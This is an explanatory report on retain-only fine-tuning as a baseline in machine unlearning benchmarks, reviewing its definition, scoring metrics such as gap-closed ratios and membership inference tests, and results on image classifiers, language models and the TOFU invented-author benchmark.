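# Fine-tuning on retained data only as a baseline in machine unlearning benchmarks

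## What retain-only fine-tuning is and how it is scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some chosen part of its training data. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Researchers now also study unlearning for copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. Removing a person's record from a neural network is harder than deleting it from a database, because the network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can point to the ones that hold a given record.

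The sure way to remove unwanted data from a model is to train a new one without it, but this takes about as much compute as the original training. Most unlearning researchers look for methods that need less. The simplest is to keep training the existing model on everything except the unwanted data and hope that the influence of the unwanted data fades. Papers call this "fine-tuning", "FT" or "Finetune"; this report calls it retain-only fine-tuning. Many unlearning benchmarks include it as a baseline, a simple method that more sophisticated ones should beat. It has a poor reputation. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes it as good at preserving a model's performance but consistently bad at forgetting.

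How poorly retain-only fine-tuning performs also matters outside unlearning. A developer who wants a model that knows nothing about some topic could filter the topic out of the training text and train a new model from scratch. Continuing to train an existing model on the filtered text would take far less compute, and is nearly the same as retain-only fine-tuning.

### The models in a benchmark

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model, which means training it further on a small specialised dataset. The dataset consists of questions and answers about ten invented people. The developer then wants the model to forget one of them, Mara.

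The questions and answers about Mara are the forget set, and those about the other nine people are the retain set. The model fine-tuned on all ten is the target model. The developer makes the retrained reference by fine-tuning the original language model, which was not trained on data about any of the ten, on the retain set alone. This is the model that would have existed if Mara had never been in the dataset, and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the unlearned model resembles it.

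Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, their report on a 2023 competition, turn this into a formal definition. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for instance), so the same recipe yields slightly different weights each time. They therefore compare two probability distributions: the weights that unlearning produces and the weights that retraining produces. For any set R of possible weights, an unlearning method must satisfy

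```
Pr[retrained in R]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[unlearned in R] + δ
Pr[unlearned in R]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[retrained in R] + δ
```

When ε and δ are both close to zero, no test can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. When both are exactly zero, the unlearning is exact. The only known way to achieve this for neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model.

### The algorithm, and two methods that add a forgetting term

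Training adjusts the weights to lower a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the right answers. For a language model, the loss on one example is the average, over the tokens (word pieces) of the correct answer, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. Write L(retain, w) for the average loss on the retain set when the weights are w, and L(forget, w) for the same average on the forget set. Retain-only fine-tuning then goes as follows:

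```
start with    w = the weights of the target model
repeat        draw a few examples from the retain set
              change w slightly, so as to lower the loss on them
stop          when a fixed budget of steps runs out
```

The amount of fine-tuning varies between papers. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a few epochs (passes through the data), which in its image-classifier experiments amounts to about 6% of a full retraining. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) specifies five epochs with a large learning rate, so that each step changes the weights more than usual. Triantafillou and colleagues stop every method at roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes. A result for "fine-tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps and the learning rate.

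Benchmarks usually run the baseline alongside methods that do use the forget set. Two of the commonest appear in Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a benchmark built on invented authors. Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, raising the loss there. The idea, as *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) puts it, is to approximately "revert" the training that put the knowledge in. Gradient difference does the same while also training normally on the retain set. Side by side, the three objectives are:

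```
retain-only fine-tuning    minimise     L(retain, w)
gradient ascent            minimise   − L(forget, w)
gradient difference        minimise   − L(forget, w) + L(retain, w)
```

Strike the forgetting term from gradient difference and retain-only fine-tuning is what remains.

### Same data, different starting point

Retain-only fine-tuning and the retrained reference both train on the retain set with the ordinary loss, so they are easy to confuse. In the example, the retain set covers nine people and excludes Mara. But retain-only fine-tuning starts from a model that can already answer questions about her, whereas the reference starts from one that was never trained on data about her.

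| Model | Starts from | Then trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | original language model | all ten people |
| Retrained reference | original language model | nine people |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | target model | nine people |

The field's terminology makes this mix-up more likely. Maini and colleagues call their reference the "retain model" and describe it as "a model finetuned with retain data only", which also describes the baseline. Their model is the reference because its fine-tuning starts from a language model that was never trained on the invented authors. They fine-tune because nobody can retrain a large language model from scratch for every experiment. *FIT to Forget* (2026) adds that the original pretraining text is usually unavailable. Benchmarks of this kind therefore insert new, artificial knowledge by fine-tuning, and the model from before that step can serve as the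 clean starting point.

Ding and colleagues express the difference in starting point mathematically, for linear regression with more weights than data points. In that setting many choices of weights fit the data perfectly, and something has to settle which one training finds. They define the three models like this:

```
target model               the smallest w that fits all the data
retrained reference        the smallest w that fits the retain set
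retain-only fine-tuning    the w closest to the target model's weights
                           that fits the retain set
```

In linear regression, retraining and fine-tuning have to fit exactly the same data, but retraining finds the solution nearest to zero, while fine-tuning finds the one nearest to the original model. Real networks are more complicated, but the result of fine-tuning still depends on the starting weights. *SMI* (2026), which compares ways of auditing unlearned models, gives this dependence as the reason fine-tuning cannot guarantee complete removal.

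### Why anyone expected it to work

The hope is that retain-only fine-tuning will cause catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while learning a new one. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on seventeen addition problems involving the number one until it had mastered them, then trained it on seventeen problems involving the number two. After a single round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in 1990 in networks that modelled recognition memory. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, tested more modern networks and found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was consistently the best at preserving the old task.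 Like the earlier work, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) treats forgetting as a defect to fix, and it explains that forgetting happens because weights that matter for the first task change to serve the second.

Unlearning researchers wanted to use this defect. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) included a "Fine-tune" baseline with a slightly raised learning rate, reasoning that training without the forget set might make the network lose its original solution to that set. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a version that trains only the last few layers, and named it CF-k, for "catastrophically forgetting the last k layers".

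Golatkar and colleagues were already wary of the analogy because a network can lose the ability to perform a task while its weights still hold information about the data. Mara's case also differs from the addition experiment. McCloskey and Cohen's network had to learn something new, but the target model already knows the other nine people when the extra training begins.

### Why benchmarks keep it anyway

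Retain-only fine-tuning needs no access to the forget set, which Goel and colleagues list among the advantages of their version. This helps in practice because a company that has already deleted Mara's data cannot run gradient ascent on it. The method does need the retain set, which is easy to provide for a dataset of nine people but hard for the pretraining text of a large language model.

Retain-only fine-tuning also does little damage to a model's other abilities. In a test where an image classifier had to forget one of its ten classes, Ding and colleagues measured 94.4% accuracy on test images after retain-only fine-tuning and 94.8% after retraining. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), a study of language models, includes a baseline called "RetainOnlyFT" and groups it with the original model as a reference for how well abilities are preserved, separate from the baselines for forgetting.

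Retain-only fine-tuning is mainly used as a control. Suppose gradient difference makes the model forget most of what it knew about Mara. Some of that forgetting might come from the extra training alone, and retain-only fine-tuning for the same number of steps on the same retained examples shows how much. Any further forgetting under gradient difference comes from the forgetting term. Few published comparisons isolate that term so well. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (Vedernikov, 2026) compares short fine-tuning on retained data with an unlearning method that has a forgetting term, but the method also adds two terms that hold the model near its old behaviour, so the difference between the two results cannot be attributed to the forgetting term alone.

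### The share of the gap closed

Raw scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, since each has its own questions and its own scale. A simple ratio helps:

```
                            target score − score after unlearning
share of the gap closed  =  ──────────────────────────────────────────
                            target score − retrained reference score
```

All three scores come from the same measure of forget-set knowledge. A share of 0 means the method left the score unchanged, and a share of 1 means it matched the reference score.

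In an example with invented numbers, the target model answers 95% of the questions about Mara correctly. The retrained reference, which was not trained on data about her, still gets 35% right because some answers are guessable. After retain-only fine-tuning, the target model scores 89%, so the share is (95 − 89) / (95 − 35) = 6/60, or 10%. If gradient difference lowers the score to 20%, its share is 75/60, or 125%, which means it has overshot the retrained reference.

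Vedernikov uses the same formula under the name "oracle-gap recovery", and his results show how it can be misread. His models judge from video how engaged a person looks, and he removes three people whose clips are unusually hard for the model to fit. On one dataset, accuracy is 68.91% before removal, 69.56% after short fine-tuning on the retained data and 70.68% after retraining, a recovery of 36.7%. On a second dataset, the recovery is 23.3%. These figures are respectable for a method with such a poor reputation, but they measure accuracy on other people's clips, so they show whether the model got better at judging engagement but not whether it forgot anyone. The gap is also tiny. In the first test, which had 1,071 clips, fine-tuning gained about seven clips out of a possible nineteen. When the original and retrained models score nearly the same, a few lucky answers can change the recovery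 figure a lot.

### Why zero is the wrong goal

Measuring how much knowledge is gone without comparing against the reference can be misleading. On the invented numbers, the retrained reference would count as having removed only 63% of the target model's knowledge about Mara (60 points out of 95), although it was never trained on data about her.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. Maini and colleagues tested two language models on TOFU's invented authors before and after training on them, using ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training and 0.98 after, while Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 and 0.87. Phi-1.5 therefore got about half of its final score before it was trained on any information about the authors. The reference may score higher still, because *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are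 Inconclusive* (2025) reports spurious correlations between TOFU's retain and forget sets, so training on the retain set alone may teach a model something about the forget set.

The right target also depends on what is being forgotten. Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from the training data of two image classifiers. The retrained networks misclassified only 15.3% and 19.3% of those images, because they had learned the class from its other images. When the researchers removed the whole class, the error rose to 100%, so zero knowledge was the correct target in that case.

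Scoring below the retrained model on the forget set can do harm. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) warns that an unusually high error on the deleted examples lets an attacker identify them as former training data. If a model talks sensibly about nine people but produces gibberish about Mara, an attacker can infer that she was in the training data. For this reason, Jia and colleagues say that a higher error on the forget set is not necessarily better. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores models by their distance from the retrained model on the forget and retain sets together. *Learning with Unlearning* (November 2026) also uses the distance from the retrained model's forget-set accuracy as its main measure.

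Matching the reference's score is weak evidence of forgetting. Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods with similar gaps in average accuracy could differ widely on a stricter test, which compares distributions of outputs example by example. Goel and colleagues point out that a mismatch does not prove that knowledge remains, since a network with random weights contains nothing about the forget set and yet looks nothing like the retrained reference model. This objection matters less for retain-only fine-tuning, because a model that still gives Mara's birthplace and the titles of her books when the reference cannot has not forgotten her.

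## Early results on image classifiers and language models

Most of the early evidence on retain-only fine-tuning dates from about 2020 to 2024. The image classifiers were small, and none of the language models would be considered strong in late 2026. The results are still useful because small models take little compute to retrain, so several researchers could train a proper retrained reference model, and sometimes hundreds of them.

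### A contest to make a model forget faces

In autumn 2023 Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, hosted the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It drew 1,121 teams. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, the organisers had trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set, about 2% of the training images, stood for people who had asked for their data to be removed. All the photographs of one person went into the same set, so nobody in the forget set also appeared in the retain set. Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models, and the code had to finish in about a fifth of the time that retraining takes.

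The organisers scored forgetting by trying to tell unlearned models from retrained ones, one photograph at a time:

```
1. run the entrant's method 512 times; retrain 512 models without the forget set
2. for one forget-set photograph, record how confident each of the 1,024 models
   is in the correct age group
3. find the cut-off (or pair of cut-offs) that best separates the unlearned
   models from the retrained ones, and note its two error rates, a and b
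4. compute   ε = the larger of  log((1 − δ − a) / b)  and  log((1 − δ − b) / a)
5. turn ε into points, halving the points for every extra 0.5
6. average the points over all the forget-set photographs
```

Here ε and δ come from the formal definition of unlearning, and δ is fixed at a small value. Suppose the best cut-off misclassifies 10% of the unlearned models and 10% of the retrained models. Then ε is about log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and the photograph contributes a sixteenth of the points it would if the cut-off did no better than chance. The final score also falls if the unlearned model is less accurate than the retrained one on the retain set or on test photographs.

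The starter code that the organisers handed out contained retain-only fine-tuning, under the name "Finetune": one epoch on the retained photographs at a learning rate of 0.001. After the contest they compared it with seven of the leading entries and five published methods, using larger samples of models. Finetune had the lowest forgetting score of them all. It classified 93.6% of the forget-set photographs correctly, while the retrained models managed 85.6%. (The paper calls this the "lowest" gap in accuracy, but in a sentence about how badly the baseline does, so the word presumably means "worst".)

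The target model classified 98.98% of its training images correctly. If it did about as well on the forget set, then one epoch of fine-tuning closed (98.98 − 93.6) / (98.98 − 85.6), or about 40% of the gap. That is much better than the method's reputation and last-place finish would suggest. But average accuracy is a poor guide to individual photographs. Under Finetune, several photographs had values of ε near the top of the range, so an attacker could easily pick out the models that had once trained on them. The better entries had fewer such photographs. Most of those entries also fine-tuned on the retain set, but only after a separate erasing step.

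### Random images and whole classes

Ding and colleagues tested the baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. They trained a ResNet-18 for 182 epochs and then fine-tuned it on the retain set for ten epochs. Fine-tuning took 2.5 minutes, compared with 82 minutes for retraining. In each run, the forget set was either a random selection of images or every image of one class.

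Their main measure was "unlearning accuracy", the model's error rate on the forget set. They also ran a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses a model's output for an image to guess whether the image was in the training data.

| Forget set | Model | Error on forget set | Forget-set images that the attacker takes for unseen | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
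| CIFAR-10, random images | Retrained reference | 5.80% | 13.91% | 100.00% | 94.30% |
| | Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.18% | 1.70% | 99.92% | 94.25% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | Retrained reference | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.81% |
| | Retain-only fine-tuning | 8.36% | 40.76% | 99.92% | 94.41% |
| CIFAR-100, random images | Retrained reference | 24.75% | 49.68% | 99.98% | 74.57% |
| | Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.11% | 5.66% | 99.97% | 75.45% |

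The one-class result appears twice in the paper, and the version in the introduction has two columns swapped. It lists the fine-tuned model's accuracy on retained images as 40.76%. A model with 94.41% accuracy on new images could hardly do that badly on the images it was just fine-tuned on, and the fuller table later in the paper has the figures in the order shown here.

The gap is much larger when the forget set is a whole class than when it is a random selection of images, because a retrained model can learn a class only if some of its images remain, as Golatkar and colleagues' results illustrated. When the removed images are chosen at random, the retrained model classifies them about as accurately as test images (94.20% against 94.30% on CIFAR-10, and 75.25% against 74.57% on CIFAR-100). The gap for random images is therefore the ordinary difference between a model's accuracy on images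 it was trained on and its accuracy on new ones. On CIFAR-10 this gap is about six points, compared with 100 points for a whole class.

The face competition probably falls in between, because a retrained model was trained on photographs of many other people of the same age, but on no other photographs of the same person.

Raw distances from the reference are misleading when the gaps differ this much. Ding and colleagues average the distance over the four measures in the table and get 4.48 points for random CIFAR-10 images and 37.84 for a whole class. The distance for random images is smaller only because there was so little to forget, and fine-tuning closed a smaller share of the gap for them than for the class. The share is at most 8.36/100, or about 8%, for the class and 0.18/5.80, or about 3%, for the random images. These limits use the assumption most favorable to fine-tuning, that the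 target model made no errors on the forget set. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning closed at most 0.4% of the gap for random images and 12% for a whole class.

The attack results seem more favourable to fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the attacker classified about 41% of the images in the forgotten class as unseen, even though the model still labelled more than 91% of that class correctly. The model had probably become less confident in its predictions without changing many of them. That could be a step towards forgetting, or the attack could just be easy to defeat.

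### Stronger membership tests

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, argue that the attacks used in most unlearning papers are too weak. Such an attack learns one rule and applies it to every example, something like "if the model is very confident, the image was in the training data". A single rule will often be wrong, because any decent model is confident about easy images whether or not it trained on them, while some images are so hard that a model gets them right only if it did.

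Their stronger attack builds a separate rule for every image. They trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and made each classifier forget 40 different sets of 200 images from a single class. That gave 10,240 unlearned models for every method. For any one image, they could find 128 models that had learned and unlearned it, and 128 that had never trained on it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence on that image, then attacked a new model by checking which curve its confidence fitted better.

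Before unlearning, both kinds of attack were right more than 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the two best unlearning methods, the ordinary attack was right less than 55% of the time, but the stronger attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Hayes and colleagues tried retain-only fine-tuning, which they call "GradDesc", with up to ten epochs and seven learning rates, but it was not one of the two best methods. One of those two was a variant of it, from Jia and colleagues, that also pushes weights towards zero. The stronger attack beat the ordinary one by a large margin on every method tested, and every method left some images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning.

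This does not directly overturn the 41% in the CIFAR-10 table, since Hayes and colleagues removed 200 images from a class, not the whole class. It does mean the figure deserves little weight, because an attack of that sort may fail because the attack itself is weak.

Hayes and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model, Google's PaLM 2 S. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers and 300 made-up ones: 100 random strings, 100 private details (such as Jane Doe's salary) and 100 false or hostile answers to harmless questions. After fifteen epochs the model could recite all 300. They then chose one group of 100 as the forget set and ran GradDesc for ten epochs. The stronger attack's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the private details and the false answers. The model's loss on the private details moved towards that of models never trained on them, so it was forgetting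 something, but the attack was still right nearly 80% of the time after ten epochs.

The random strings behaved differently. After two epochs they were hard for the attack to identify. But the model's loss on them kept moving, past the loss of models that had never seen the strings, and by the tenth epoch the attack worked as well as it had at the start. This overshoot is strange for ordinary training on other data. The methods might be mislabeled, because for another experiment on the same strings the paper's text names gradient ascent and the figure's caption names GradDesc. If the result is right, it is a rare case of retain-only fine-tuning causing too much forgetting, and it occurred on text that resembles nothing else in the training data.

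### Harry Potter, harmful answers and false answers

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) was one of the first studies of unlearning in large language models. The researchers experimented on OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. They aimed to stop a model from producing certain outputs and did not test whether it ended up like a retrained one. Their results therefore lack the reference score needed to compute the share of the gap closed.

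They also had to improvise a retain set. They fine-tuned on 2,000 batches of one or two passages each from BookCorpus, a collection of books that was part of OPT's training data. This is a very small sample of the data the models were trained on.

For the first test, they trained each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to ensure it had seen the book. They then gave it 200 characters from the novel and compared the next 200 characters it generated with the real text. If the overlap in wording passed a threshold, they counted it as a leak. For the second test, they asked questions designed to draw out harmful answers, and a separate moderation model judged the replies. For the third, they asked misleading questions and counted how often the reply was closer to a known false answer than to the true one. The last column of the table shows results for gradient ascent with an extra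 term to protect the model's normal behaviour.

| Test | Model | Before | After fine-tuning on BookCorpus | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter leaks | OPT-1.3B | 15% | 78% | 0% |
| | OPT-2.7B | 74% | 80% | 0% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 81% | 81% | 0% |
| Harmful answers | OPT-1.3B | 47% | 34.5% | 1% |
| | OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 15% | 1.5% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 54% | 51% | 2% |
| False answers | OPT-1.3B | 58.5% | 48% | 11% |
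| | OPT-2.7B | 60% | 48% | 10.5% |
| | Llama 2 7B | 49.5% | 48% | 13% |

Fine-tuning had almost no effect on Llama 2. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 54% to 51%, a difference of six answers on the 200-question test, and its rate of false answers fell by about three in 200. Gradient ascent sharply reduced every figure, mostly by making the models reply with blanks or gibberish, which Yao and colleagues accept as better than a harmful reply.

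Yao and colleagues attribute the jump in OPT-1.3B's apparent leakage of Harry Potter, from 15% to 78%, to the model's originally poor writing ability. Even after training on the novel, it mostly answered with short, unrelated sentences. After training on BookCorpus, it could continue a story and generated longer passages about Harry Potter, which crossed the threshold even though they were made up.

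That explanation is convincing, but it casts doubt on the test. If invented passages count as leaks, the leak rate measures something like the ability to write plausible Harry Potter prose, and a model that had never trained on the novel might score high too. The threshold was low, at a tenth of the average score for sentences drawn at random from the book. A retrained reference would have settled this. The 81% for Llama 2 shows that fine-tuning changed nothing the test can detect, but it doesn't show how much of the book the model had originally memorised.

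### Why harmful answers fell in the OPT models

The baseline appears to work only on harmful answers. On OPT-2.7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 52.5% to 15%, and it fell by almost the same amount, to 16%, on harmful questions that Yao and colleagues had kept out of their unlearning data. The same model's output of memorised text did not fall at all. There are mundane explanations for this difference, though it could also mean that a general habit is easier to remove than a particular text.

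One difference between the two tests is the learning rate. According to their appendix, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the OPT models at a learning rate of 0.00002 for the harmful-answer test but 0.000002 for the Harry Potter test. Each step changed the weights about ten times as much in the harmful-answer test, where the baseline seemed to succeed. For Llama 2 the difference was a hundredfold, so the tests do not compare two kinds of knowledge under the same treatment. But the learning rate cannot explain everything. Llama 2 had the highest rate in the harmful-answer test and barely changed, and even the lower OPT rate transformed how OPT-1.3B wrote.

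The kind of text is another factor. BookCorpus and Harry Potter are both prose from books, so fine-tuning on BookCorpus gives the model practice at the skill the leak test requires. The harmful-answer test requires a different skill, answering questions, which this practice can displace. In one of the paper's samples, the prompt is a question about which country has the dumbest population. The original model says the US, then Japan. The fine-tuned model replies with a line of dialogue, as if from a novel, instead of answering. A moderation model would rate that reply less harmful, but the fine-tuned model has not unlearned anything about insulting nations.

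The paper's other measurements support this reading. "Diversity" is the share of distinct tokens in the replies to harmful questions. "Quality" is another model's score for replies to ordinary factual questions, where higher is better.

| Model | Harmful answers | Diversity | Quality on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 47% → 34.5% | 0.787 → 0.582 | −3.60 → −5.26 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% → 15% | 0.823 → 0.572 | −3.61 → −5.41 |
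| Llama 2 7B | 54% → 51% | 0.355 → 0.394 | −3.34 → −2.94 |

Fine-tuning on retained data reduced harmful answers only in the two OPT models, whose replies also got worse in general. The third model's replies did not get worse, and its harmful answers did not fall. In both OPT models, the diversity of replies dropped by more than a quarter. The quality of their ordinary answers fell much further than under gradient ascent, which cut OPT-2.7B's harmful answers to 1.5% while leaving its quality score at −3.28. This suggests that fine-tuning reduced harmful answers by making replies worse in general rather than by removing harmfulness specifically.

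Still, general damage does not account for the size of the effect. Diversity and quality fell by nearly the same amount in both OPT models, yet harmful answers fell by 12.5 points in OPT-1.3B and 37.5 in OPT-2.7B. OPT-2.7B's replies also became much less like what the original model would have written. A score for how unlikely the replies are under the original model rose from 2.72 to 3.80, while for OPT-1.3B it hardly changed. The larger model may have drifted further into writing fiction, but the evidence can't confirm this because it covers only three models and no run varies the learning rate or the text alone. False answers also fell more in the models that lost much of their diversity and quality, by 10.5 and 12 points in the OPT models compared with 1.5 points in Llama 2, which had no such loss.

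### Quiz questions, medical notes and emails

Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, did retrain their language models, which makes their test of the baseline easier to interpret. They used OPT and a similar family, GPT-Neo, in three sizes from 125 million to 2.7 billion weights. They trained the models on sets of quiz questions and then tried to make them unlearn 128 or 256 of the examples. The baseline was one more epoch of training on the remaining examples, and the reference was a new model trained on the same remaining examples for five epochs.

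Their measure of memory is called exposure. It ranks a forgotten example among other texts of the same length by how likely the model finds it:

```
exposure  =  log2(number of texts)  −  log2(rank of the forgotten example)
```

The comparison texts were 1,000 passages from a corpus of European Court of Human Rights cases. An example to which the model assigns a higher probability than all of them has an exposure of about 10, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of about 1. Good unlearning should lower an example's exposure.

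Gu and colleagues ranked five methods by how well they removed examples from language models across four datasets. Retain-only fine-tuning had an average rank of 4.75 on GPT-Neo and 4.88 on OPT, where 5 is last. On two of the datasets, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MathQA (maths problems), it raised exposure, a measure of memorisation, in all 24 combinations of model family, size, dataset and number of removed examples.

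This result has limited significance, since all but one of the 24 rises were 0.33 or less. Retraining lowered exposure by at most 0.22 on these two datasets, and in several cases the change was zero to two decimal places. Exposure here therefore barely depends on whether a model ever trained on an example, which leaves almost no gap for unlearning to close. The rises probably occurred because another epoch of training on quiz questions raises the probability the model assigns to all quiz questions, including the ones it should forget, relative to a passage from a court case.

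The gap is much clearer in the second experiment by Gu and colleagues. They trained the smallest GPT-Neo and OPT models for fifteen epochs on medical transcriptions, and separately on emails from the energy company Enron. They picked 128 long texts from each collection, prompted the models ten times with the first ten tokens of each text, and counted how many texts the models had memorised.

| Method | Medical, GPT-Neo | Medical, OPT | Enron, GPT-Neo | Enron, OPT |
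|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 16 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 16 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on the retained data closed none of the gap in any of the four cases. The extra epoch took about an hour each time, whereas gradient ascent took between 4 and 24 seconds and removed roughly half of the memorised texts. One epoch is short compared with the fifteen epochs of original training, so a longer run might have done more. Even so, this is the cleanest early result on language models, because the measure is how much text a model reproduces, and the reference model reproduces none.

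Gu and colleagues read through the medical texts that were hardest to remove and found that many contained nearly identical passages. Medical notes are full of stock phrases, and if the retained notes repeat the same phrases, fine-tuning on them reinforces part of what the model is supposed to forget. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the retrained models learned from the same retained notes and could not reproduce any of the 128 texts. The retained notes may have been enough to preserve texts that a model had already memorized.

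## Forgetting invented authors in TOFU

Gu and colleagues used real medical notes, so a language model might have been trained on similar notes before the experiment. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids this problem by using invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write profiles of 200 such authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs, for a total of 4,000 pairs. The target model is a language model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. It then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) while still answering questions about the others.

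Although TOFU is widely used, the original paper does not run retain-only fine-tuning as a baseline, and scores from later papers are hard to find. The evidence on how well it performs is therefore indirect, and comes from TOFU's limit on compute, the scores of related methods, and one experiment that trained on unrelated text.

### The authors

In a trial run with a plain prompt, GPT-4 invented 50 authors. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and most of their book titles contained words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" or "whispers". Maini and colleagues then fixed details such as each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and had GPT-4 write the profile around them. The final authors are more varied, but GPT-4 still wrote them all from one template, so a model can guess some facts about an author it was never trained on.

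### How TOFU scores a model

TOFU scores a model's knowledge of a single question in three ways. The simplest is ROUGE, here the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is a ten-word sentence ending in "Historical Fiction". A wrong answer that only replaces those two words with "Romance" still matches the other eight and scores 0.8.

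Answer probability does not require the model to write anything. It is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for length:

```
answer probability  =  P(correct answer | question)^(1 / number of tokens)
```

The third score, the truth ratio, compares true answers with false ones. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer and writes five wrong answers in the same style. The rewording matters because the target model may have memorised the exact original sentence.

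```
                average, over the wrong answers, of  P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)
truth ratio  =  ──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                P(reworded correct answer | question)^(1/length)
```

Suppose a model gives the reworded correct answer a probability of 0.50 per token and the wrong answers 0.05 on average. The truth ratio is 0.1, which means the model clearly favors the correct answer. A model with no information about the answer will give similar probabilities to both, so its ratio will be near 1.

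Two summary scores combine these. Model utility measures what the model can still do. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, the three scores on each of three sets of questions (the retained authors, real authors, and general facts about the world), with the truth ratio flipped so that higher is better. A single low number lowers a harmonic mean sharply. If eight of the nine numbers are 0.9 and the other is 0.01, model utility is 0.08.

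Forget quality is meant to show whether the model has forgotten. Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio on every forget-set question for both the unlearned model and the retrained reference. They then use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to measure the largest vertical distance, D, between the cumulative curves of the two sets of numbers. The forget quality is the test's p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a distance at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A p-value near 1 means the test found no detectable difference between the unlearned model and the reference. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally treated as evidence that they differ.

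### Six updates

Maini and colleagues require the work of unlearning to grow in proportion to the size of the forget set. They reason that a company receiving one person's deletion request should not have to process its whole training corpus. An epoch is therefore one pass through the forget set, and a method may use at most one retained pair for every forgotten pair. All their methods run for five epochs in batches of 32, with a learning rate that rises gradually to 0.00001 during the first epoch.

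Retain-only fine-tuning has no use for the forget set, but the same rule would limit how many retained pairs it could train on:

| Forget set | Retained pairs per epoch | Updates in five epochs | Updates for one full pass over the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2 authors) | 40 | about 6 | about 124 |
| 5% (10 authors) | 200 | about 31 | about 119 |
| 10% (20 authors) | 400 | about 62 | about 112 |

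The original fine-tuning took 625 updates. With the 1% forget set, the baseline would get about six updates and train on at most a twentieth of the retained pairs. Even with the 10% set, it would stop just past halfway through its first pass.

These few updates would also be small. The target model already answers questions about the retained authors almost word for word, so training on them again leaves little loss to reduce, and the weight decay in these settings is too slight to matter over so few steps. Maini and colleagues found that the weights barely changed at a tenth of their chosen learning rate. Under TOFU's rules, the baseline would probably leave the target model almost unchanged. This is a prediction based on the settings rather than a measurement, and a researcher who ignored the compute rule could train for much longer.

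### The missing baseline

Maini and colleagues test four methods, all of which train on the forgotten questions in some way. Two are gradient ascent and gradient difference. A third raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The fourth trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with phrases like "I'm not sure", alongside ordinary training on the retain set. The "retain model" in their charts is the retrained reference, not the baseline.

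Later papers have mostly kept this choice of methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the four original methods and added newer ones. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) and *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) both used a shared code library, and neither includes retain-only fine-tuning in its comparison. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2026) also leaves it out of its listed methods, though it includes "retain-only retraining" as a reference for what deletion should look like. Somebody may well have run the baseline on TOFU, but none of these papers reports a score for it.

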